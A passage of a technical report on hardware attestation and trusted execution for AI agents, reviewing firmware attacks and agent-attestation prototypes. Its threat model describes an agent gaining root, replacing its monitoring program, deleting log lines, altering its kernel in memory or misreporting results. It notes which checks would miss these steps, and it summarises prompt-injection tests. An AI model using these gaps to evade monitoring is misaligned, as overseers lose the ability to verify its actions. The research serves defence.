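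| Key extraction (May 2026) | Root access on the host and control of its firmware | Attestation: an attacker could forge reports for any firmware version | No action needed, in the reply that Shen and Qin print |
| Mior (November 2026) | The hypervisor and the main firmware | Secrecy, integrity and attestation | Security firmware dated August, with an update for server makers planned for December, according to The Hacker News |
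| Skyfall (November 2026) | The hypervisor | Secrecy | Microcode dated August, with an update for server makers planned for November, according to The Hacker News |

Microcode is low-level software inside the processor, and a patch to it can often repair a flaw without new hardware.

The key extraction is harder to dismiss than AMD's reply suggests. AMD reasoned that the attack depends on an earlier flaw it had already disclosed, and AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* says that firmware has blocked that flaw since 2021. But Shen and Qin assume an attacker who can reinstall old firmware. Once that attacker has the chip's secret, they can forge a report showing the newest firmware. A verifier that requires up-to-date firmware would accept the forgery, so a cautious owner might refuse these chips altogether.

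Updates should work better against the other flaws. A SEV-SNP chip derives its signing key partly from its firmware version, and a newer version's key can't be computed from an older one's. If the company's verifier requires the repaired version, a machine with older firmware should fail the check. Recent attestation reports also list which repairs are active.

### Which of these attacks could an agent use?

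An agent that can only issue commands can't insert an interposer, so it couldn't carry out TEE.fail, WireTap, Battering RAM or DDRop by itself. But it might benefit if a person extracts an attestation key from one server, because software anywhere could then use that key to sign false evidence. The company can limit this risk by accepting reports only from the chip in its own server. That isn't always possible, because AMD also lets cloud providers sign reports with a different kind of key, whose certificate doesn't identify the chip.

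The software attacks matter most if the agent is on the host and the monitoring program is in the TEE. On many Linux servers the hypervisor is part of the host's kernel, so an agent with root access could probably control it. Control of the hypervisor would meet the stated requirement for Skyfall, but Mior also requires control of the main firmware. All the attacks in the table come from specialist researchers, and none of their accounts describes an agent using one. But some have published their code, which makes repeating an attack much easier than discovering it.

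An agent inside the confidential virtual machine can't use any of these attacks until it breaks out to the host, typically through a flaw in the hypervisor. Narayanan and colleagues counted 111 reported vulnerabilities over a decade in KVM, a widely used hypervisor, although that figure includes many kinds of flaw. The agent would have little reason to break out unless the company had put a virtual TPM or a monitor at the higher privilege level. If neither is there, an agent with root access can already change the programs, settings and logs around it without affecting the launch measurement.

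An attacker can also send the verifier to the wrong machine without physical access to the company's server. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into encrypted connections that rely on attestation. A client could check a legitimate server and still send its data to a compromised one, because the evidence identifies the software and not the server's location. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The weakness affected real products, including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately. It resembles the cuckoo attack on TPMs, and a verifier still needs to know which machine is responding when that machine has a TEE.

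## Why are agents' machines harder to attest than ordinary servers?

Agents' machines are harder to attest because an agent's ordinary work changes them. Attestation compares measurements with values that somebody approved in advance, which works best on a server that runs the same few programs for months. An agent that compiles code and tests software may, on any night, run programs that didn't exist that morning.

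### What an agent's work depends on

An agent's actions depend on much more than the programs on its server. The system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* measures the agent's code, the software that coordinates its work, the models and the user's input. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design tested in simulation, checks the model, the tools and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) before each model call, but it doesn't measure the programs, the container or the host. A container packages a program with the files it needs and separates it from other programs, but it normally shares the host's kernel.

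Some of these parts have stable reference values, and others change during a normal job. The table's entries for the host, credentials and log collector are inferences from ordinary servers.

| Part | Does it have a stable reference value? | What changes during normal work |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Yes, for firmware and the kernel, until the next update | Running programs and the contents of memory |
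| Container or virtual machine | Yes, for the image it starts from | Files, processes and memory |
| Model weights | Yes, until the operator changes the model | Nothing |
| Instructions | Yes for a fixed system prompt, no for the user's request | Each request, and any text the agent reads |
| Tools | Yes, if the operator fixes their versions | Their output, and any packages the agent installs |
| Credentials | No | Other systems issue, renew and cancel them |
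| Log collector | Yes for the program and fixed settings, no for the log | New entries |

A container matches its approved image only when it starts. *TideSand* (2026) explains that an agent's sandbox (the isolated environment where it runs code) has to keep files, processes and memory throughout the task because later steps build on earlier ones.

A valid credential doesn't show that an agent's model or machine is intact. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), an agent can present a correctly issued credential while running a compromised model on a tampered-with machine.

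### Programs that nobody has approved

Agents routinely run code that no human has reviewed. *Sandlock* (2026) gives as examples model-proposed commands, scripts from package repositories, build steps and third-party plugins.

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured what agents did in 144 runs of software engineering tasks, 111 with GLM-4.7-Flash and 33 with Claude Haiku 4.5. The median run took 8.1 minutes. Bash commands took up 98.8% of GLM's tool time and 80.6% of Haiku's. Running tests was the largest part of this, and installing packages took about 10%. GLM spent another 27% of its Bash time on short Python snippets.

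The researchers also repeated one task three times. Each run produced different code changes in a different number of files, so a list of approved hashes from one run probably wouldn't have covered the next. The tasks in the study were all programming tasks, though, and an agent that only answers email might create few programs or none.

No version of the company's approved list handles the agent's new programs well. If the server blocks every program that isn't on the list, the agent can't test a program it has just compiled. If the list exempts the agent's working folder, the agent can do its job, but the verifier gets no information about the programs there. If the company automatically adds every new hash, the verifier will approve whatever the agent writes.

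In the Keylime study that Sasaki and colleagues summarise, updates alone caused false alarms on ordinary servers. In the test by Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues, also on ordinary servers, one unapproved script got a machine cut off. Judging from that test, a coding agent under the same policy would probably lose its connection during its first job.

The company can still give its monitoring program a fixed reference value, because the agent has no legitimate reason to change that program. New programs that alter something else are harder to identify as tampering. If the agent compiles a program that deletes a line from the job log, IMA's list may show only one more unfamiliar hash among hundreds.

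### Scripts and interpreters

Many of an agent's programs are scripts, and IMA may record only the interpreter that runs them. An interpreter can have the kernel check a script before running it, but only if the interpreter's developers have added that step.

Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* (2024) describes two settings that determine how the interpreter should use the result of the kernel's check. Under the first, the interpreter should refuse files that fail the check. Under the second, it should refuse commands supplied directly, such as a line of Python that an agent types, unless they arrive through a file that passes the check.

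Both settings are off by default, so the interpreter runs everything, though administrators can still record the requests. The documentation suggests turning both on for system services that should run only trusted scripts. That could suit the company's monitoring software, but it would stop an agent from running short pieces of Python directly.

### Short-lived containers on a shared kernel

A server may start and discard hundreds of containers in a day, all using one kernel. Ordinary IMA records programs from every container in that kernel's single measurement list. According to *IMA Namespacing design considerations*, notes by Linux kernel developers, measuring activity inside containers could produce huge logs on the host, and cloud operators with short-lived containers might choose not to measure it.

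Developers have tried to separate the records by container. Mao and Chang describe research that splits IMA's list and PCRs between containers. In February 2023, Berger posted the fifteenth version of a set of patches to give each container its own IMA (*ima*, 2023). Separate lists would make it easier to see which container ran a program, but somebody would still have to decide which programs to approve.

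The need to start agents quickly also makes attestation harder. Kubernetes is a widely used open-source system that distributes containers over a group of machines, called nodes. Its *Agent Sandbox* keeps a pool of containers already running so that it can assign one to an agent in milliseconds. A measurement taken when the container started would predate the agent's job, so it couldn't cover the agent's instructions or anything the agent did later.

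### Attested Kubernetes nodes

Engineers have had more success attesting the nodes themselves. In *Trusting the Cloud-Native Edge*, Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2024) built a system for nodes outside a secure data centre, where somebody might tamper with the hardware. Each node had a TPM, and a modified version of Keylime checked its firmware and kernel. The node received the credentials to join the group only after passing this check.

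In a test with a laptop as the node, the laptop passed attestation and joined when it ran approved software. When it started with an unknown kernel, the verifier reported the failure within seven seconds and the laptop received no credentials. When it joined and then restarted with an unapproved kernel, the system withdrew its permissions. Over 50 successful starts, attestation added an average of 10.28 seconds, for a total of 20.91 seconds. That delay is small for a node that runs for weeks, but it would be noticeable if every short job needed a new node.

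These tests covered only what the node loaded at start-up, not the containers it ran. A node that failed them also kept its access to the local network. Thijsman and colleagues also point out that a node with a newer kernel than the reference fails just as a compromised one does. They would prefer graded trust, where, for example, a node with an older kernel could still do less sensitive work.

Red Hat's 2026 preview of confidential clusters, in which Kubernetes nodes run as confidential virtual machines, deals with part of the update problem. It calculates the expected start-up measurements from the operating system image and recalculates them whenever the owner updates the cluster. A new worker node gets the key to its encrypted disk only if its measurements match. The preview doesn't yet attest the nodes that control the cluster.

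### Attesting a group of containers

Kubernetes starts containers in small groups called pods. An existing design, Confidential Containers, puts each pod in its own confidential virtual machine, but the attestation evidence covers only the operating system. In *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead put many pods in one virtual machine and give each pod separate evidence.

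One option is to add each pod's hash to a register that software can only extend, like a PCR in a TPM. The register would then change whenever a pod started. To check one pod, a verifier would need a log of every pod started since the machine booted, and that log would keep growing.

The system therefore measures the stable parts of the machine, freezes the register, and from then on refuses any new pod that requests special privileges. When a pod requests evidence, a trusted service identifies the pod and hashes its specification, which lists its images, start-up commands and settings. The processor then signs the register together with a value derived from that hash.

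The register didn't change when the researchers started 20 pods after the freeze. A pod that claimed another pod's identity received evidence with its own identity. Producing the evidence took about 24 milliseconds. Each extra idle pod needed about 2 megabytes of memory, compared with about 2,075 megabytes under Confidential Containers. This memory saving would matter less for agents, since Zheng and colleagues found that a single agent's memory use could peak at 2 to 4 gigabytes.

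The shared kernel is a drawback because a pod that took control of it could endanger all the others. The specification describes only how a pod starts, so if an agent in an approved pod wrote and ran a new program, the hash of the specification would stay the same. This is an inference from the design, as the researchers didn't test it with agents.

### MITRE's controls for AI workloads

The MITRE draft by Spina and colleagues adds controls for AI to its layers of evidence. Model weights can exceed 100 gigabytes, so hashing them separately at start-up would cause a long delay. The draft instead relies on authenticated encryption, which detects changes to the encrypted file as the machine decrypts it. This adds little work because the machine has to decrypt the weights anyway. But anyone who has the encryption key could encrypt altered weights that pass the check. The draft therefore also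 requires the model's publisher to sign a list of the model's files. If the machine compares the decrypted weights with this list, it should detect the substitution.

The draft calls for hashes of the files that contain the model's instructions (system prompts, filter rules and safety policies). Operators also sign a list of the databases and documents that the model may consult, and software on the machine monitors for connections to anything else. These checks can show that the approved instructions are in place, but not that the model follows them. Spina and colleagues say that attestation of the infrastructure can't cover malicious instructions hidden in text that the model reads.

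They also acknowledge that IMA may miss scripts and code generated during a job, and recommend monitoring how programs behave as well. They give a program unexpectedly starting a command interpreter as an example of suspicious behaviour. That is a useful warning on a web server, but it would probably mean very little for a coding agent, since Zheng and colleagues' agents spent most of their tool time in one.

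### Who may change the reference values

Someone with valid rights to install software could approve a harmful version. The MITRE draft therefore divides control of the reference values between the platform's vendor and its customer, the tenant. The vendor sets the values for the kernel, the operating system and the platform's monitoring software, and the tenant can't override them. The tenant sets the values for its own applications and may add data sources within the platform's limits. The verifier has to keep the two sets apart, for example by requiring different signing keys.

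Spina and colleagues designed this division to protect against a malicious insider, but it would presumably also apply to an agent with the tenant's administrative rights. Such an agent couldn't approve an altered kernel. However, the company installed its own monitoring program, so that program's reference value would probably be in the tenant's set, where the agent could replace it.

The draft also recommends hashing the verifier's policy and including the hash in the evidence. That could reveal the replacement if someone outside the agent's control knows what the hash should be.

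### Many machines and the cost of false failures

A large AI job may need many machines, each with several GPUs. Under the MITRE draft, a machine with eight GPUs must supply a report for each one, and if one fails, the whole machine fails. The draft leaves training across several machines to future work, along with attestation between agents that communicate from separate TEEs. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* has a similar gap because it doesn't recheck agents that a request later reaches in another organisation.

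More checks mean more chances of a false failure. Suppose an operator has 1,000 machines with eight GPUs each and checks every GPU once a minute, which makes 11.52 million checks a day. If one check in ten million fails by mistake, the operator will get about one false failure a day. If a genuine problem occurs once a month, only about 3% of the failures will be genuine.

The Trusted Computing Group explained in May 2026 why such errors are expensive. A verifier's decision may determine whether an operator scraps a machine, and one wrong signal can lead an operator to scrap hardware worth millions. AI supercomputers with hundreds of racks cannot run without nearly every component, so widespread failures could leave the whole computer idle. The group wants attestation to become reliable enough that nearly every failure reflects a real problem, but gives no figures for how close operators are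 to this.

If an agent's container failed a check by mistake, the company could start a new one without scrapping its server. But Zheng and colleagues point out that stopping the old container would lose the context the agent had built up during the job.

The operator could avoid these problems by recording failures without acting on them, but the Trusted Computing Group warns that sending results to a log nobody checks has no effect on security. The verifier must be able to withhold something, such as access to data, from a machine that fails. Operators who expect most failures to be false alarms may be reluctant to allow this.

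## What has been built to attest AI agents?

Researchers have built several prototypes that attest AI agents, but most defend against someone other than the agent, such as a cloud provider that could alter it, a developer who could lie about its safety features, or an outsider who could hijack it. Two designs from late 2026 assume that the agent's machine may be compromised, but nobody appears to have tested either against an agent that had taken control of its machine and was trying to hide that.

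### Omega and the cloud operator

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* presents Omega, which runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine. The assumed adversary controls the cloud provider's infrastructure, including the hypervisor, storage and network. A customer who uses one of these agents wants evidence that the right agent ran with the right model and that nobody altered the answer.

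Omega uses three of the processor's privilege levels. A trusted monitor with a virtual TPM runs at the highest, the software that manages the agents runs at the next, and the agents run at the lowest. Measuring everything for every request would be slow, so Omega measures the stable parts once and reuses the results. In tests, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Attesting a request's input and output took about 0.2 seconds.

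The researchers used Tamarin, a protocol-checking tool, to prove that if a report is valid, a genuine Omega system computed the answer. The proof assumes that the AMD hardware's own reports are sound, so an attacker who can forge them could still deceive the customer.

Attestation can't control what an agent does, so Omega also checks each call to an outside tool or another agent against a policy. The researchers tested these policies with five types of attack that planted malicious instructions in the agent's context. One told the agent to email a file of secret keys to a stranger. The attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without policies and never with them, although for one type this depended on the user refusing to confirm the action. The tools were mock-ups. The researchers also wrote a policy to suit each type of attack, so the result shows that enforcement works when the policy's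 author has anticipated the attack.

Omega's policies only partly restored the agents' usefulness. The best of three models made the correct tool call for 99% of ordinary prompts. That rate fell to 71.2% with planted instructions and recovered to 81% when Omega enforced its policies.

Omega logs the calls and its decisions about them. If an agent inside Omega sent its commands to the company's server through an outside tool, this log could give the company a second record of Tuesday night's job. But the agent must not be able to change the log, and the prototype lacked the privilege levels that are supposed to prevent this. The researchers only estimated the overhead those levels would add, and they also ran their tests without the measured start-up. They assume that a component keeps behaving as it did when Omega measured it, so the design doesn't cover a component that somebody takes over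 later.

### Proof that a safety filter ran

A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's messages or actions and blocks unsafe ones. The developer of an online agent could advertise a guardrail but skip or weaken it, and users would have no way to tell. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that lets an honest developer prove that the guardrail ran.

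The developer puts an open-source guardrail and a wrapper program in a TEE, which measures both. The developer's agent loads afterwards, so its design stays private, and the wrapper passes its inputs and outputs through the guardrail. The TEE then signs the measurement together with a hash that covers the exchange:

d = H(user's message, agent's answer)

A user who knows the expected measurement can check that the approved code produced this answer to this message.

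Jin and colleagues simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed evidence in 100, and the agent's answer in another 100. Verification detected the change every time. Hashes and signatures are designed to reveal such changes, so the test mainly shows that the researchers had connected the parts correctly.

Running in the TEE made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. Producing the evidence took about 100 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The Amazon server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small server without a TEE.

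Jin and colleagues warn against presenting the proof as evidence of safety. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails they used, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test. A malicious developer could also study the public guardrail and find ways around it.

The TEE never measures the agent, which is a bigger problem for detecting hidden changes. If a flaw in the wrapper let the agent run commands inside the TEE, the agent could bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only prompts, not executable code. This could work for a chatbot, but not for an agent that has to write and run programs in the same TEE.

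### AEGIS and the hijacked agent

An outsider can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads. The agent still has its user's permissions, so the attack resembles unchanged software misusing valid permissions. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this attack with AEGIS, a system for shared supercomputers. AEGIS checks the agent's actions, whereas most attestation checks what a machine has loaded.

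AEGIS gives each agent a profile of what its task should require, such as which files, network addresses and tools it may use and how much data it may send. The user can write the profile, start from a template, or have a language model derive it from the task description. AEGIS ties the profile to the agent's job so that nobody can substitute a more permissive one.

On each machine, an eBPF program in the kernel records when the agent opens, reads or writes files, connects to the network, sends data or starts a program. Every second, a collector signs these records and sends them to a central verifier, which compares them with the profile. AEGIS can slow the job, remove its access to shared storage, suspend it or end it, depending on how serious the violation is. The verifier also looks for patterns across agents, because one agent could leave data in a shared folder for another to send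 out.

Li and colleagues tested the live system on four classes of attack, with three trials of each.

| How the attack worked | What revealed it | Median data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a file on shared storage | Forbidden file and network address | 68 bytes |
| Instructions left in a temporary folder by another user's job | Forbidden network activity | 50 bytes |
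| A compromised tool that returned instructions | Access to a sensitive file, and rules on sending data out | 519 bytes |
| Two or more agents cooperating to move data out | Forbidden file, and one agent reading what another had written | 503 bytes |

AEGIS detected every attack, with a median delay of about half a second. The researchers started each attack halfway through a one-second reporting interval, so the delay mostly reflects the interval. With reports every ten seconds, detection took five seconds. The verifier used less than 0.055% of processor time with one-second reports. In separate simulations with ten agents, the overhead ranged from 0.33% for jobs that mostly compute to 3.87% for jobs that mostly read and write data.

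The researchers also replayed the attacks in a controlled setting with parts of AEGIS turned off. The constraints alone detected three of the four attacks (75%). AEGIS needed an optional list of known malicious instruction patterns to catch the fourth, which used a compromised tool. Rules about file paths alone caught none. The researchers designed all four attacks, so neither the 75% nor the full system's 100% is a good estimate of how AEGIS would do against an attacker who knew about it.

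AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 legitimate actions. But even if those actions were a random sample of normal work, this result would be consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 7%. At that rate, an agent that takes hundreds of actions a night could trigger many false alarms.

Unlike a hash, a profile can capture some of what a permission is for. If the profile for Tuesday's job didn't allow the agent to pause monitoring, pausing it would be a violation even though the agent's account had permission. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS misses anything the profile doesn't rule out and responds only after a violation.

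Li and colleagues assume that the adversary starts without root access and that the kernel, the collector and the job scheduler are intact. If a hijacked agent gained root access during a job, AEGIS might record the steps that led to this, but its later records would be unreliable. AEGIS also monitors individual system calls, so it would probably miss file operations made through io_uring unless the administrator had disabled io_uring.

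### Binding an action to a TPM quote

An agent's signed record of its actions can be false if somebody has altered the software that writes it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) combines such a record with evidence about the machine. The adversary is an operator who claims that an audited model did the work when a different one did.

A TPM quote has room for a small piece of data that the requester supplies, normally a nonce. Sokolov adds a hash of the action's recorded outcome, so the TPM signs the outcome's hash, the nonce and the PCR values together. One of the registers, PCR 3, represents the model.

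Suppose the company's server records that a job took two hours and obtains a quote for that outcome. The verifier makes the usual checks on the quote and also recomputes the supplied data from the outcome and its own nonce. Sokolov tried four cases.

| Case | Signature and supplied data | PCR values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good state, new nonce | Valid | Match | Accepted |
| Different model measurement in PCR 3 | Valid | Don't match | Flagged as contradicting the operator's claim |
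| Old quote sent in reply to a new nonce | Wrong nonce | Not the cause of the failure | Treated as out of date |
| Forged outcome sent with the first case's quote | Wrong outcome | Not the cause of the failure | Rejected |

In the second case, the signature is valid because the TPM correctly reported its register values, but PCR 3 shows a different model. The third and fourth cases fail because the supplied data doesn't match the verifier's expected values. If somebody later changed the job's duration from two hours to two seconds, the quote would no longer match the record.

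The experiment used a software emulator instead of a real TPM. For the model measurement, Sokolov put a placeholder value in the register instead of the hash of an actual model, and the action record was artificial. The verifier was also a simplified stand-in that didn't check the certificates that show a TPM is genuine. Sokolov therefore presents the result as a demonstration that the protocol can work, not as a hardware-based guarantee.

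Even with a real TPM, the binding would protect the outcome only after it was signed. If altered software reported a false outcome, the binding would preserve it, as a tamper-evident log would. The company also usually couldn't check the record by rerunning the model, because a model's output often depends on random choices.

### Checks in the same process, and draft standards

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* deals with agents that send requests to other organisations. Its threat model includes outsiders, malicious insiders, stolen certificates and compromised agents. It checks the agent's model, tools and system prompt, as well as the sender's identity and certificate and each attempt to read or change a database.

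The researchers simulated 14 attacks with five models, usually in 75 trials each. The share of attacks stopped rose from 43% without these defences to 84% with all of them. For the 11 attacks measured the same way throughout, it rose from 40% to 80%. The attestation checks made the biggest difference when an attacker replaced the model. The substitute did its job normally, so nothing stopped this attack without the checks, but the checks stopped it every time. They also raised the share of system prompt alterations stopped from 27% to 100%. The defences made little difference against instructions hidden in data, and only about half of those attacks were stopped.

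The attestation part took only 0.2 of the about 174 microseconds that all the checks took per request, because it consisted of simple comparisons within the same process as the agent, with no signed evidence from outside. An agent that controlled that process could presumably change the comparisons or their results. The simulation also identified an approved tool by its module and function names, so a tool with altered code but the same names might pass. The released software has a related weakness, because it relies on reports from the calling agent's host and can't independently detect false ones.

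ATI's released software uses the Entity Attestation Token, a general format for attestation claims. Sokolov reports that this format became a proposed internet standard, RFC 9711, in 2025. The standard doesn't define any claims specific to AI. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) proposes some, including the hash of a model's weights, an identifier for its training data and a list of the services the agent may call. The hardware or protected environment beneath the agent would report the model's hash, so the verifier wouldn't have to trust the agent to report it.

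This proposal is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit, and its February version was due to expire on 20 August 2026 unless renewed. Two related drafts, both unfinished in mid-2026, would standardise the format of verifiers' verdicts. A common format would help the company's verifier read evidence from different makers' agents, but it wouldn't ensure that the evidence is true. A list of services an agent may call also doesn't show which ones it has called.

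### Agents that control their own machines

The adversary assumed in each design affects which parts must be trustworthy. The last column below lists the parts an agent must not control for the company to rely on the result.

| System | Main adversary | What must stay outside the agent's control |
|---|---|---|
| Omega | A dishonest or compromised cloud operator | The monitor, policy checks and log in the same virtual machine |
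| Proof-of-Guardrail | A dishonest or careless developer | The wrapper and guardrail inside the TEE |
| AEGIS | An outside attacker who hijacks the agent | The kernel, collector, verifier and scheduler |
| Sokolov's experiment | An operator who misstates which model or machine was used | The software that measures the model and records the outcome |
| ATI | Outsiders, insiders and compromised agents | The host and the process that runs the checks |

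An agent with root access on an ordinary server could control several of these parts. None of the five sets of tests gave an AI agent that access.

*Airlock* instead assumes that the agent may control everything in its own virtual machine, including the kernel. It therefore keeps the policies and real passwords in its second, protected virtual machine, along with the audit log. The agent's machine has no disk or network connection of its own, so its file and network requests must go through the second machine. The second machine also sends its log to an outside ledger that accepts only new entries. If the agent later took over the second machine too, it could falsify new entries but not change those already in the ledger, the same limit as in *Agent Flight Recorder*.

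If the company's server used this design, replacing the monitoring program's file would leave a record outside the agent's reach. Deleting a line from the job log would probably be recorded as a write to the log, but *Airlock* summarises reads and writes, so the record might not show which line had changed. An agent that altered its kernel only in memory could leave no record, because this doesn't require a file or network request. *Airlock* also doesn't check whether the agent had a good reason for a permitted action.

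*Airlock* uses an emulator to check that the system works and a small development board, which imitates Arm's protections in software, to measure its speed. Across 12 tasks, the system raised the average time from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or to 95.0 seconds with the outside ledger. The claim that a compromised kernel can't get around the second machine rests on the design, since the evaluation didn't include a hostile agent trying to break out.

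Enclawed, which also runs on supercomputers, has faced more direct attacks. In *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, Metere (2026) accounts for an adversary who has compromised the machine that launches jobs or one of the machines that run them. Each machine has a separate hardware device that holds its signing key. A job may continue only while a group of coordinating machines keeps renewing its permission, and each renewal requires a newly signed message from the device. If the permission expires, a supervising program pauses the job.

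Metere, whose company makes Enclawed, reports that the system blocked or stopped unauthorized work in each of 12 live attacks, some with dishonest coordinators. Supervision added about three seconds to a job's start-up time. In a separate test, 16 AI agents followed planted instructions and tried to launch 24 forbidden jobs. Enclawed refused all 24 and allowed all 108 legitimate launches.

The test with AI agents covers forbidden requests, which an agent can make without controlling the machine. Metere's summary of the 12 live attacks doesn't mention an AI agent with root access. The hardware device reports only whether somebody has tampered with the device itself, so its report probably wouldn't reveal an altered kernel on the same machine. Enclawed doesn't check a job's input files or what the agent says about the results, and Metere acknowledges that an agent can misreport a correct result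 without breaking any rule.
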